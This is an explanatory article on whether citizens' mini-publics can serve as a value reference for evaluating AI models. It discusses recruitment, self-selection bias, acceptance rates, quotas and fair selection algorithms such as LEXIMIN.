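# Using mini-publics as a value reference for AI models: selection by lot, small samples and dropout

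## What a mini-public is and how its verdicts are used to judge a model

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, recruited at least partly by lot, who learn about a public issue, discuss it and give a judgement on it. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the idea in 1970 under the name "minipopulus". In his fuller 1989 version, quoted in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025), perhaps a thousand people drawn at random from all citizens would deliberate on one issue for about a year, meeting by telecommunications, and then announce their choices.

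Public authorities have since taken up the practice in a smaller form. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tracked 716 cases in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, involving more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens. Between 2016 and 2018, an Irish assembly of 100 citizens considered the constitution's abortion clause and other matters. The government then called a referendum on the clause, as Česnulaitytė recounts in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD survey of the field.

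Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, need a standard for judging a model's values or its influence on the people who talk to it, but people disagree about what that standard should be. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using a procedure to set it. People who disagree about which way a model should move opinion may still agree that informed discussion among a random cross-section of citizens is a fair way for people to change their minds. The panel's verdict is its recorded position on one question after discussion, given as a share in favour or a mean rating. A value reference is a set of verdicts against which researchers score a model.

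### From a population list to a verdict

Organisers start from a list that stands in for the population, such as an electoral register or a range of telephone numbers, but no such list is complete. Spada and Peixoto note that official registers may omit immigrants, homeless people and residents of informal settlements. O’Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, add prisoners, hospital patients and soldiers on active duty, who often have no chance of selection.

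The organisers draw names at random from the list and send out invitations. In the "civic lottery", a method named by the Canadian organisation MASS LBP, they typically send 10,000 to 20,000 letters giving the event's purpose, length and dates. The people who reply that they are willing to take part, usually a small minority, form the pool. A second lottery then picks the panel from the pool. This draw has to respect quotas, which are lower and upper limits on how many members may come from a given group, so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex, education or other characteristics the organisers have chosen. Most of the problems with using mini-publics as a measuring instrument come from the step between the two draws, when people decide for themselves whether to take part.

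The panel members then study balanced information, question experts and talk in small groups with a moderator. What they produce depends on the kind of mini-public.

In a deliberative poll, a design that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford, members answer the same confidential survey before and after the discussion. O'Flynn and Sood point out that nobody asks them to reach a decision, let alone a consensus. The result is two distributions of private answers to each question, one from before the discussion and one from after. In a large example, the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, 526 registered US voters met in Dallas for four days in September 2019 to discuss the main issues of the coming presidential election. Unlike in a civic lottery, organisers usually survey a random sample first and then invite those respondents, or a random part of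 them, to the event. Researchers can therefore compare the initial opinions of people who declined with those of people who came.

A citizens' assembly takes longer and produces written recommendations. Its members meet over many weekends, can ask for more experts, and draft the recommendations together. They then vote on them, most often by majority and often with a minority report. Česnulaitytė's averages, from cases up to 2019, show roughly how much the two formats differ, with the shorter and more common citizens' jury for comparison.

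| Form | Average number of members | Average days of meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed collective recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | Collective recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Survey answers and changes in them |

A mini-public's name is not a reliable guide to its design. Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because their design fitted that category better.

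The deliberative poll has a practical advantage for work on models because its questions have a fixed wording, which researchers can put unchanged to a model or to people who have just talked with one. But members of an assembly partly write their own options. Spada and Peixoto observe that separate assemblies would end up ranking different sets of options, which makes it hard even to combine their results with one another. This difference is probably why the comparisons with models published in 2026 use deliberative polls.

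### Typical sizes

Few mini-publics have been as large as the thousand people Dahl proposed. When Spada and Peixoto examined the OECD's database in July 2024, the median mini-public had 40 participants, three quarters had fewer than 78, and only six cases had more than 800. Most are small largely because authorities often use them for local questions, such as where to build a hospital, which have little need of a national sample. According to Česnulaitytė's *Key trends*, about half of the cases up to 2019 took place at the local level, on matters such as urban planning, and the citizens' jury was the most common form.

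Deliberative polls are larger. The four US polls that Hewitt and colleagues use had between 393 and 962 participants. The smallest, the 2023 Meta Community Forum, was about AI. Its members considered, among other things, how human-like a chatbot should be and which sources and perspectives it should draw on.

### What a verdict measures

Suppose that 70% of a panel's members say, after a weekend of discussion, that a chatbot should always name its sources. This figure is usually a poor estimate of the population's present opinion, because the members learned things during the discussion that the rest of the population does not know. Their answers before the discussion, or an ordinary opinion poll, would be a better guide.

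The reader could also take the figure as an estimate of the deliberated population opinion, meaning what the whole population would think if everyone went through the same process. Deliberative polls aim to estimate this, and the OECD's *Innovative public participation* describes a similar aim when it says deliberation produces "public judgements rather than public opinion". No one can put a whole population through the process, so every claim about this opinion is an inference from the people who attended.

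The most modest reading is that 70% of these people reached this judgement. On this reading the figure has no sampling error, because it describes only the people in the room, but whoever uses it has to explain why their judgement deserves attention. Spada and Peixoto reach a similar position. They advise defenders of mini-publics to stop claiming that mini-publics represent the population, and to justify them by the excluded groups they bring in or by the protection they offer against domination by organised minorities.

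A mini-public's input representativeness is how well its members' preferences reflect those of the population before the mini-public begins. Its output representativeness is how closely its final decision matches what the population would decide after a similar process. Ordinary survey statistics can handle input representativeness, because the members have not yet met and their answers are independent. Once they start talking, their answers are no longer independent, because one persuasive member or one badly run session can push a whole group in the same direction.

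Spada and Peixoto therefore compare a mini-public to a single treated group in a medical trial that treats people in groups. The outcome reflects both the treatment and chance effects particular to that group, and adding more members to the same group does not average those effects out. They suggest recruiting one large representative sample, dividing it at random into several independent mini-publics and averaging the results. To their knowledge, nobody has done this yet. They leave open whether a simple process such as a deliberative poll, run on a very large stratified sample, would do nearly as well. A panel with perfect input representativeness can still lack output representativeness, and a value reference that claims to stand for considered public opinion needs both.

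### Lafont's objection and Fishkin's reply

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, raises a problem that better sampling would not solve. She argues that mini-publics appeal to democrats because they seem to be both a mirror and a filter. Random selection makes the members resemble the people, and information and discussion refine their raw opinions. But members who have changed their minds hold views that the rest of the population does not, which makes them more like experts than like ordinary citizens. If discussion had changed nothing, a regular poll would have done just as well. Lafont concludes that "the filter claim undermines the mirror claim", and that presenting the panel's views after discussion as the voice of the people is a kind of usurpation.

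Lafont (2020) also argues, in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, that individuals who accept a panel's conclusion on a contested question are deferring blindly. The panel splits on such a question even though the minority has heard the same evidence as the majority, so someone who was not there cannot know which side they would have joined. They have no reason to expect that the majority's decision matches the one they would have made with the relevant information. Lafont's example is a majority in favour of allowing gene editing of human embryos. The practice might be permissible because it is harmless, or because its benefits outweigh serious risks, and a person who adopts the conclusion without knowing which cannot tell what else they have committed themselves to.

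Fishkin accepts that a mini-public's views can differ from the public's, but he rejects the conclusion drawn from this. Spada and Peixoto summarise the answer that he and other proponents give, which is that a mini-public is not meant to represent raw preferences. On this view, the gap between the panel and the public is the reason for holding one. Fishkin's example is a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan on moving the state pension to individually funded accounts. Support fell from 69% before the discussion to 29% after it, once members had considered that they would carry the investment risk themselves. A government that wants to listen to the public has to choose between these two majorities, and most citizens had no part in producing either. Fishkin argues that the government need not follow the later one blindly, because outsiders can examine the reasons for the change.

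The two disagree much more about authority than about measurement. Lafont objects to letting mini-publics make binding decisions without ratification by the citizens. She assumes for the sake of argument that the sampling works, and grants that a deliberative poll would then reflect what the majority would think if it were informed. Her objection therefore applies to a developer who claims that a model "agrees with the public" because it matches a panel, but not to one who claims only that the model matches an estimate of considered opinion, provided the estimate is good. Her point about individuals applies more directly to models. A user who would have ended up in the panel's minority has no particular reason to be content with a model that follows the majority, so a value reference that keeps the full split of opinion is better than one that records only the winning side.

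### Three uses with models

The most obvious way to use a mini-public's verdicts is to ask a model the same questions and score how well its answers match. *Utility Engineering* (2025) comes close to this. It proposes a citizens' assembly as the reference for correcting a model's preferences, and describes training an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match a simulated assembly based on profiles from US census data. Before the training, the model's choices agreed with the simulated assembly's majority vote 73.2% of the time. Because no citizens met, the case for a mini-public's authority does not extend to this figure.

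A model can also influence its users' opinions, whatever its own answers would be. Hewitt and colleagues therefore had people discuss proposals from deliberative polls with a chatbot, and compared the average shifts in opinion with those in the polls. This comparison requires surveys both before and after discussion, which a citizens' assembly does not normally supply.

The remaining use of a panel is to test simulated people. Some researchers hope to replace costly deliberative events with language models that simulate citizens, and they can check how well the simulation works by comparing it with a real deliberative poll. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran such a test against a South Korean poll on nuclear reactors in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, and *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses America in One Room as its human baseline.

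These uses require different things of the panel. To test only whether simulated members behave like the real ones, researchers need an accurate record of the real members, and it hardly matters whether those members were typical of their country. Anyone who scores a model's answers or its influence usually wants the verdict to represent people outside the panel, so any fault in recruitment or discussion can distort the comparison.

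### Sampling error and bias

Those faults are of two kinds, and a larger panel affects them very differently. Suppose 10,000 people are invited, of whom 6,000 favour some rule for chatbots and 4,000 oppose it. If a lottery picks 40 of them and all 40 come, about 24 should be in favour, but the number will vary by chance from one panel to the next. Spada and Peixoto work through the same case and find that 95% of such panels would show support somewhere between 45% and 75%. This variation is sampling error. It doesn't consistently favour either side, and it shrinks as the panel grows. With 400 members, the range narrows to roughly 55% to 65%.

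Now suppose people can decline the invitation, and one in ten of the supporters accepts but only one in twenty of the opponents. The pool then holds 600 supporters and 200 opponents, so support in it is 75%. A panel of 40 drawn by lot from this pool will have about 30 supporters, and a panel of 400 will have about 300. The larger panel's figure varies less from draw to draw, but it still centres on 75% when the true figure is 60%. This is bias, an error that goes in the same direction each time. Quotas for age and sex will not remove it if supporters are more likely than opponents to accept within every age group and in both sexes.

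Low acceptance biases the pool only when people's reasons for declining are correlated with their opinions on the question. If one in twenty people on each side had accepted, the pool would have been much smaller but still 60% in favour. Organisers who know only the age, sex and education of the people who declined cannot directly check for such a correlation.

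## Who accepts an invitation to take part

Self-selection is the difference between people who choose to take part in a mini-public and people who do not. It can occur at any step where people are free to say no. To judge how much self-selection was possible, a reader needs to know how many people the organisers approached, how many agreed and how many came. Dividing each number by the one before it gives the rate for that step, and multiplying the rates gives the share of the people approached who joined the panel.

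### Two recruitment records

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of people at each step of recruitment for the 2023 Meta Community Forum. Meta held the forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023, as separate online events in four countries. In the United States, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,082 people and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Of these, 1,357 (33.2%) were interested. The organisers invited 968 of them (71.3%) and kept the other 389 as a control group. In total, 393 people took part and completed the final survey, which is 40.6% of those invited and 9.6% of those YouGov surveyed.

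The middle rate depends on how many people the organisers chose to hold back, not on anyone's willingness to take part. Leaving it out gives 0.332 × 0.406, or 13.5%, which is roughly the share of survey respondents who would have taken part if the organisers had invited everyone interested.

Saying "interested" in a survey commits respondents to nothing, and the other countries' figures suggest that it predicts attendance poorly. Brazil had the highest share of interested respondents (38%) and the lowest turnout among those invited (32%). In Spain only about a third were interested, but 44% of those invited came. The organisers had aimed for 200 participants per country, so they too expected many people not to turn up.

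The published record begins with the 4,082 people who had already signed up for YouGov's opt-in survey panel and then answered this survey. Nobody can calculate the rate at which people join the panel, because there is no list of those who could have joined but did not. The 9.6% is therefore a share of willing survey-takers, not of American adults.

America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas, started from a better sample. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, drew registered voters from AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members come from randomly chosen households. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy, 2,741 people in the group eligible for the event completed the first questionnaire, and 526 (19.2%) took part. That is twice the Meta forum's 9.6%, but the fairer comparison is with 13.5%, because NORC had separated the control group before the questionnaire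 and the 2,741 do not include it. The Dallas rate is still higher, although taking part required a flight and several days away from home.

A random panel also loses most people before any event begins, but here the loss can be measured. In NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus Project Report* for a January 2026 survey, the weighted recruitment rate (the share of sampled households that joined the panel) was 24.9%. Of the 3,695 panel members NORC selected for that survey, 1,144 (31.0%) completed it. Multiplying the two rates gives a cumulative response rate of 7.7%. If the 2019 sample had responded at the same rate, the 526 people in Dallas would represent about 1.5% of those originally sampled (0.077 × 0.192). The true figure for 2019 will differ, but it is likely to be of this order, far below 19.2%.

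Some people are never invited because they are not on the list. NORC estimates that AmeriSpeak covers about 97% of US households. It misses people whose only address is a post office box, and some people who live in new buildings or at addresses missing from the postal service's file. In 123 areas where the postal file was poor, NORC sent staff to list homes in person, which added more than 80,000 rural households. Households without internet access can answer by telephone.

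Cheaper lists leave out more people. Spada and Peixoto note that landline directories were once a good basis for sampling but became unreliable as people moved to other devices, and that online recruitment can leave out people with limited internet access. Where no usable list exists, organisers can sample places instead of names, as a global citizens' assembly did when it used satellite imagery to distribute its invitations at random.

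### Typical acceptance rates

The OECD's database is the best collection of acceptance rates for mini-publics in general. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 4% across 343 cases. Nine in ten were below 11%, and only four cases were above 40%. About half the cases in the database have no acceptance rate. Organisers may be less inclined to report a very low rate, in which case the true median would be lower. The reported rates also need some cleaning. Spada and Peixoto discarded one of 367% and 26 of zero.

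Even the plausible figures do not all measure the same thing. For the UK's 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, the organisers contacted 5,000 people. Of these, 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the acceptance rate is 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, collects rates from many countries and warns that organisers calculate them in very different ways. All three of his own Belgian cases have a rate of about 3%, but in one this is the share of people who volunteered and in another the share who turned up.

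| Mini-public | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | 19.2% | Took part, out of eligible members of a random panel who answered a survey |
| Meta forum, US | 9.6% | Took part, out of members of an opt-in panel who answered a survey |
| British Columbia, electoral reform | 7.4% | Returned the invitation letter |
| Netherlands, electoral reform | 6.2% | Returned the invitation letter |
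| G1000, Belgium | 3.0% | Agreed to come, out of people contacted by telephone |
| Climate Citizens Parliament, Belgium | 3.0% | Volunteered, out of 2,500 people who received a letter |
| G100, Belgium | 2.6% | Came on the day, out of 115 telephone numbers called |

The two American deliberative polls have higher rates than the assemblies partly because their count starts later and leaves out people who do not answer surveys. The table therefore does not show that the polls had less self-selection.

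### Why people refuse

Whether an acceptance rate of 3% biases a panel depends on why the other 97% did not accept. Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined to join one of the three Belgian events, speaking with each for 45 minutes to two hours. He identified six reasons for declining, and many people had more than one.

Three reasons for declining came up often. Some people wanted to keep their free time for family or work. A mother of three with a self-employed husband explained that the weekend was the only time the family had together. Others had a wedding, a class or a relative in hospital on the day, and several were sorry to miss the event. A third group doubted that the mini-public would have any effect. They did not insist on binding decisions, but they wanted some assurance that its message would reach people outside the event.

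The remaining reasons were less common. Some people felt unqualified, like the construction worker who would gladly have advised on a new roundabout but not on the social security system. Some disliked speaking in front of strangers. One woman who could not face a group often signed petitions online, so she was put off by the meeting rather than by politics. Others rejected politics altogether and thought the invitation was a manoeuvre by politicians, even when the organisers were private citizens.

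Some of these reasons for declining are more worrying than others if the panel's verdict is to be used as a value reference. People who decline because they have a wedding to attend probably have much the same views on chatbots as everyone else. People who expect every consultation to be manipulative may well trust technology companies less, so a panel without them will tend to be too trusting. People who feel unqualified could be especially scarce on a panel about AI, because the subject sounds technical. Holding the event online removes the need to travel, but participants still have to meet strangers.

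Jacquet's interviews can't be used to estimate how common each reason is in the population. He sought a varied sample rather than a representative one, and he could only speak to people who agreed to be interviewed, so people who refuse every request are missing from his study too. None of the three events paid its participants, so the interviews don't cover the effect of payment.

Jacquet (2019), in *The Role and the Future of Deliberative Mini-publics*, found that participants were attracted by company, the chance to learn, a sense of civic duty and the prospect of informing decision-makers. A taste for company and learning might affect how readily someone changes their mind in a discussion, though it has no obvious connection with views on most policies. Such an effect would matter for a comparison that uses shifts in opinion.

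### Is it only the usual participants?

Mini-publics might mostly attract the people who already go to political meetings. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans dislike politics, get involved only to keep corrupt politicians in check, and would leave politics alone if it were cleaner.

Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) tested the stealth theory in *Who Wants To Deliberate*. The theory predicts that people will be more interested in getting involved when politics is more corrupt. The researchers asked 404 people whether they would be more or less interested if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then asked the same about these groups having more influence. Only 8% answered as the theory predicts, while 62% would be more interested if politics were cleaner and 30% gave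 the same answer both times. When the question was about joining a discussion with a member of Congress, people drawn in by cleaner politics outnumbered those who fit the theory by more than eleven to one.

Neblo and colleagues also studied how willing people were to take part in hypothetical sessions, and how they responded to a real invitation to an online discussion with their own representative. Far more people were willing than the sceptics had expected. Willingness was strongest among people who were less likely to take part in ordinary party politics, and who saw deliberation as a partial alternative to it. This is the best evidence that a panel with a low acceptance rate need not be made up of activists.

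Neblo and colleagues acknowledge that members of a survey panel may be unusually willing to participate, which would inflate the overall level of interest. Jacquet objects that a hypothetical wish to take part does not explain why people decline invitations to real events. The American study partly addresses this objection because it included a real invitation, but joining an online session with one's own representative takes much less commitment than attending an assembly over several weekends.

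Studies of who attends mostly find that advantaged people are moderately overrepresented. Jacquet's review of earlier work describes participants as better educated, older and more often male than the population, as well as more interested in politics and more confident that they can influence it. He adds that these differences are much smaller than in traditional political activities. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*, a study of the Lisbon Citizens' Assembly, which reserves no seats for particular groups, finds that participants more often have white-collar jobs and more formal education, as elected politicians do.

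Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly is more instructive because we have figures on its members' opinions as well as their backgrounds. Luxembourg nationals made up 53% of both the assembly and the population. Members were somewhat more likely to hold a master's degree (40%, compared with 30% of the population). The political differences were larger. Among members, 43% found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the public, and 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60%. The most serious difference for an assembly on climate was that 77% of members put protecting the environment ahead of jobs and economic opportunities, while 51% of the public thought that economic issues should come first.

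People who accept an invitation can also differ from the general population in personality. In 2023 the Austrian government invited 14,999 people to one-day assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, in *Representative Personalities?*, measured how far participants believed that their own actions determine what happens to them, a trait psychologists call locus of control. Participants averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, against 3.50 in a survey of the general population. That gap is just over 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a trait that no organiser sets quotas for. Age could explain part of it, since the survey targeted people aged 18 to 59 and the assemblies also admitted older people.

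The clearest evidence that acceptance can depend on opinion also comes from Austria. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn financed a mini-public, the Good Council for Redistribution, to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million of her inheritance. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) compares the people who registered with the Austrian population. About 24% of Austrians considered the distribution of wealth fair, but only 13% of those who registered did. With 10,000 invitations, this implies that about 8% of the people who thought it fair registered and about 16% of those who thought it unfair, the same two-to-one ratio as in the invented example of the chatbot rule.

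### Experience with chatbots

A panel on chatbots could go wrong in a similar way if people who like the technology are more willing to spend a weekend talking about it. Among the US participants in the Meta forum, 59.5% had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the discussions. That looks high for October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

A proper comparison needs a population survey from the same months with the same wording. Fewer people would say yes to a question about ChatGPT alone than to one that adds "or similar chatbots", and use was growing so quickly that a survey from a few months earlier or later would be misleading. The reported share changed even within the forum. After the discussions, 71.3% of US participants reported having used such a chatbot. Some presumably tried one between the two surveys, while others may have realised that something they already used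 counted.

It is still possible to work out how much an excess of users would matter. If users on the panel think like users elsewhere, and non-users like non-users elsewhere, the error in a verdict is

(share of users on the panel − share of users in the population) × (support among users − support among non-users).

Suppose that 30% of American adults had used a chatbot, and that support for some proposal was 10 percentage points higher among users than among non-users. The panel would then overstate support by 0.295 × 10, or about 3 points. If the gap were 30 points, the error would be about 9 points.

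Chang and colleagues report that the two groups generally held similar views, which points to the lower end of this range for most questions. But non-users tended to be more cautious and were much less supportive of letting chatbots be offensive, so an excess of users could matter a good deal on that subject. The differences generally narrowed during the discussions, so this bias should affect the later verdicts less than the earlier opinions.

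YouGov weighted the US results by age, sex, education and race. Like quotas, these weights correct for chatbot use only to the extent that it varies with those characteristics. Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they can generalise the results to the whole population.

### What raises acceptance

Organisers can invite people more than once. The G1000's recruiters rang people back several times if they hesitated, but the event still ended up with the same 3.0% as the Climate Citizens Parliament, which recruited by letter. This doesn't prove that calling back is useless, because the two events differed in too many other ways. For its survey panel, NORC follows up about one in five of the households that do not respond at first, normally with an express mailing and then a visit from an interviewer. It deliberately picks more households likely to contain young adults or members of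 minorities. Few organisers of mini-publics could afford this, and joining a survey panel is a smaller commitment than attending an assembly.

Organisers can also change the invitation letter, which costs almost nothing. Bechtold and colleagues randomly varied the wording of the Austrian invitations. The standard version asked for ideas and solutions, while another told people that their personal perspective counted and that the assembly wanted to hear from those who rarely have a say. The second version raised acceptance by roughly a sixth. It also brought in participants who felt less in control of their lives, which narrowed but did not close the gap with the population.

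Bechtold and colleagues report that this letter did not work on people without the Matura, the Austrian secondary school leaving certificate. Their analysis is not conclusive, because the regression has no separate term for education. It therefore appears to compare less educated recipients of the new letter with all recipients of the standard one, including better educated people, who accept more often anyway.

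Many advocates hope that people will be more willing to take part once mini-publics are a regular part of government. Supporters cite acceptance rates above 10% in Ireland and Belgium. Spada and Peixoto are sceptical, and the OECD's figures give their view some support. In the OECD's database, the Belgian assembly had a rate of 3%, and the two Irish ones had 10% and 7.5%. Georgia reached 44% and Bologna 17.5%, though Georgia and Italy had almost no earlier experience of citizens' assemblies. Jacquet's interviews suggest that people care whether taking part will have some effect, but official backing does not guarantee that it will, and may even put off those who distrust politicians.

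The most striking example in favour of pay is the Good Council, which offered its members €1,200 per weekend, whereas the Austrian government's climate assembly had paid €100. Of the 10,000 people invited, 1,424 (14.2%) registered, when Haselmayer would have expected about 5% from earlier cases. The council had no official standing, but it had €25 million to give away and coverage in the international press, so we cannot tell how much of the increase was due to pay. Haselmayer's survey of motives offers some support for paying people, since payment mattered more to the unemployed and to those with less interest in politics.

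Spada and Peixoto caution that large payments might introduce biases of their own, which nobody has yet studied properly. The Good Council's pay did not make its pool representative. University graduates were 2.3 times as common among those who registered as in the population, and people with only compulsory schooling were 0.38 times as common. Still, the high acceptance rate gave the organisers enough volunteers of every kind to choose from. They had 126 candidates for the 12 seats meant for people with only compulsory schooling.

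## Drawing the panel by stratified lottery

Because the pool seldom resembles the population, organisers set quotas for the second draw. They find panels within the pool that satisfy every quota and pick one of those panels at random.

### Setting the quotas

A quota is usually a narrow range. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) gives the example of a panel of 100 that must include 30 to 36 people with a college degree and 64 to 70 without one. Organisers need this leeway because a pool may contain no panel that meets several exact targets at once. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021), by Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, reports that this once happened to the Center for Climate Assemblies when it set exact targets.

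Gąsiorowska (2023), in *Sortition and its Principles*, examined how 29 European citizens' assemblies chose their members in 2020 and 2021. Organisers typically set quotas for gender, age and place of residence, and many added education, ethnic group, socio-economic status or attitude to the assembly's topic. Most matched their quotas to the population's proportions, but three Polish cities gave each district seats in proportion to the square root of its population, so a district with four times as many people got twice as many seats. This gives small districts more seats than their share of the population would, so a researcher estimating opinion across the whole city would have to weight the answers to correct for it.

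### What an education quota repairs

Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, half of them graduates. Suppose also that 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates support a proposal, so true support is 50%. If 6% of the graduates volunteer but only 2% of the non-graduates, the pool contains 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates. Of these, 210 graduates and 30 non-graduates support the proposal, or 60% of the pool. An education quota corrects this. A panel with 50 graduates and 50 non-graduates will have, on average, 35 supporters from the first group and 15 from the second, or 50% in all.

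The quota cannot correct for self-selection within each education group, however. Suppose that supporters are also keener to take part than opponents, at a ratio of 5 to 3 in both groups. Support among the graduates who volunteer is then

(70 × 5) / (70 × 5 + 30 × 3) = 79.5%,

and among the other volunteers it is 41.7%. A panel of 50 graduates and 50 non-graduates will have about 40 + 21 = 61 supporters. If graduates still make up three quarters of the pool, a plain lottery would have given 70%, so the quota removes only about half of the error. Nobody could tell this from the panel's make-up, which matches the population's education exactly.

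Weighting the answers afterwards, as YouGov did for the Meta forum, has much the same effect as stratifying the lottery, but it cannot change who took part in the discussion. Spada and Peixoto add that weighting would be hard to justify in an assembly that makes decisions, where each member's vote is supposed to count equally. Deliberative polls avoid this problem because they don't make decisions.

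Quotas also make a result slightly more precise, even when the pool is unbiased. In a simple random sample of n people, the variance of the share in favour is p(1 − p)/n, where p is true support. This is 0.25/n when support is 50%. Some of this variance comes from chance differences in how many graduates the lottery picks. An education quota removes that part and leaves only the variation within each group. If support is 70% in one group and 30% in the other, the variance within each is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the quota reduces the variance of the result from 0.25/n to 0.21/n, or by 16%.

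The margin of error, which is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, depends on the square root of the variance, so it falls by only about 8%. With 100 members, it falls from 9.8 percentage points to 9.0, the same gain as adding 19 people to an unstratified sample. This example assumes a 40-point gap between graduates and others. If the gap were 10 points, the variance would fall by just 1%. Spada and Peixoto observe that survey researchers do not normally justify a smaller sample by stratifying. The main use of stratification in a small panel is to rule out extreme draws, such as an all-male panel.

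### Finding panels and choosing among them

With a single quota, the draw is easy. In the first version of the education example, organisers can draw 50 of the 300 graduates and 50 of the 100 non-graduates. Each graduate then has a one-in-six chance of being picked, and each non-graduate has a one-in-two chance. No lottery that meets the quota can give everyone the same one-in-four chance.

With quotas on six or seven characteristics, finding even one valid panel can be difficult, and no known method is sure to be quick for every pool. Older programs filled the seats one at a time, drawing at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a problem with the quotas later. They usually found a panel eventually, but organisers couldn't control each volunteer's chance of being on it.

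Flanigan and colleagues ran one of these programs, which they call LEGACY, 10,000 times on each of ten real pools. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, had been using it to select panels. In nine of the ten pools, at least one person had almost no chance of being selected. These people tended to have several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. In a typical pool, one of them might be an older graduate from a well-represented region.

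Their replacement, LEXIMIN, calculates the odds before the draw. It looks for the fairest lottery over valid panels, meaning the one in which the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has the highest chance possible. If several lotteries tie, it compares the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on. LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels and calculates the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates, until no further panel would help. The last step is to draw one of these panels at random, using the calculated odds.

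Four of the ten pools show how much difference this made:

| Organiser | Pool | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

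LEXIMIN improved the chance of selection for many volunteers. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

Fifteen of the assemblies that Gąsiorowska studied used this kind of algorithm. Two Polish cities generated six panels by another method and rolled a die to choose one. In Ireland, France and Scotland, pollsters contacted people and signed up those who were willing and fitted an unfilled quota.

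Treating volunteers more fairly does not necessarily make a panel more accurate, however. LEXIMIN doesn't change who is in the pool, so it would still produce about 61% in the second version of the education example. In one pool, Flanigan and colleagues also found that the two programs were about equally accurate in representing groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as young women. A researcher who uses a panel's verdict as a value reference therefore has little reason to distrust it merely because the organisers used an older program.

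LEXIMIN can also be used to choose whose preferences a model is trained on. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used it to draw a panel of 145 raters from PRISM, a public data set of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The panel matched the US population on seven characteristics. They trained Llama models on the panel's preferences alone, then judged them by 75 principles that a representative US panel had produced. These models ranked above those trained on everyone's ratings.

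The raters in this panel did not deliberate, and not all of them were American. Sana and colleagues included raters from every country in the data set in the pool, so a graduate from another country could fill a seat meant to represent an American graduate. The panel still met its quotas because none of the quotas covered nationality.

### Correcting for each person's chance of volunteering

LEXIMIN equalises chances only among people already in the pool. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tried to equalise everyone's chance of getting from the population to the panel. If person i volunteers with probability qᵢ when invited, their method selects that person from the pool with a probability proportional to 1/qᵢ. People from groups that rarely volunteer therefore have a better chance of being selected once they are in the pool.

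In the education example, a graduate volunteers with probability 0.06 and a non-graduate with probability 0.02. The method selects each non-graduate in the pool with probability 1/2, three times the graduates' 1/6. An invited graduate therefore reaches the panel with probability 0.06 × 1/6 = 1%, and an invited non-graduate with probability 0.02 × 1/2 = 1%. A plain lottery for 100 seats among all 10,000 people would have given them the same chance if everyone had been willing to serve.

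Nobody knows qᵢ, because organisers have the characteristics of the people who volunteered but not of those who ignored the letter. The researchers therefore compared the pool with a general population survey, which includes both kinds of people but doesn't distinguish between them. They assumed that a person's chance of volunteering is a baseline probability multiplied by one factor for age, one for education, and so on. They could then estimate the factors that best explain why the pool differs from the survey.

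The researchers tested the method on Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly of 110 people that met in 2020. The organisers had written to 30,000 households, containing about 60,000 eligible people, and the analysis covered 1,715 volunteers (2.9% of those eligible). The researchers compared them with 1,915 British respondents to the European Social Survey. Education had the strongest effect on volunteering, and older, urban, male and non-white people were also more likely to volunteer. The lowest estimated chance of volunteering among people in the pool was 0.78%.

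With these estimates, each group's expected number of seats came within one of its proportional share, but on any single panel the number could be up to five seats off, which is looser than most organisers would accept. The researchers then simulated a population of 60 million people and found that everyone had nearly the same chance of reaching the panel. Under the Sortition Foundation's older program, some people had less than half of an equal chance and others had 1.3 times an equal chance.

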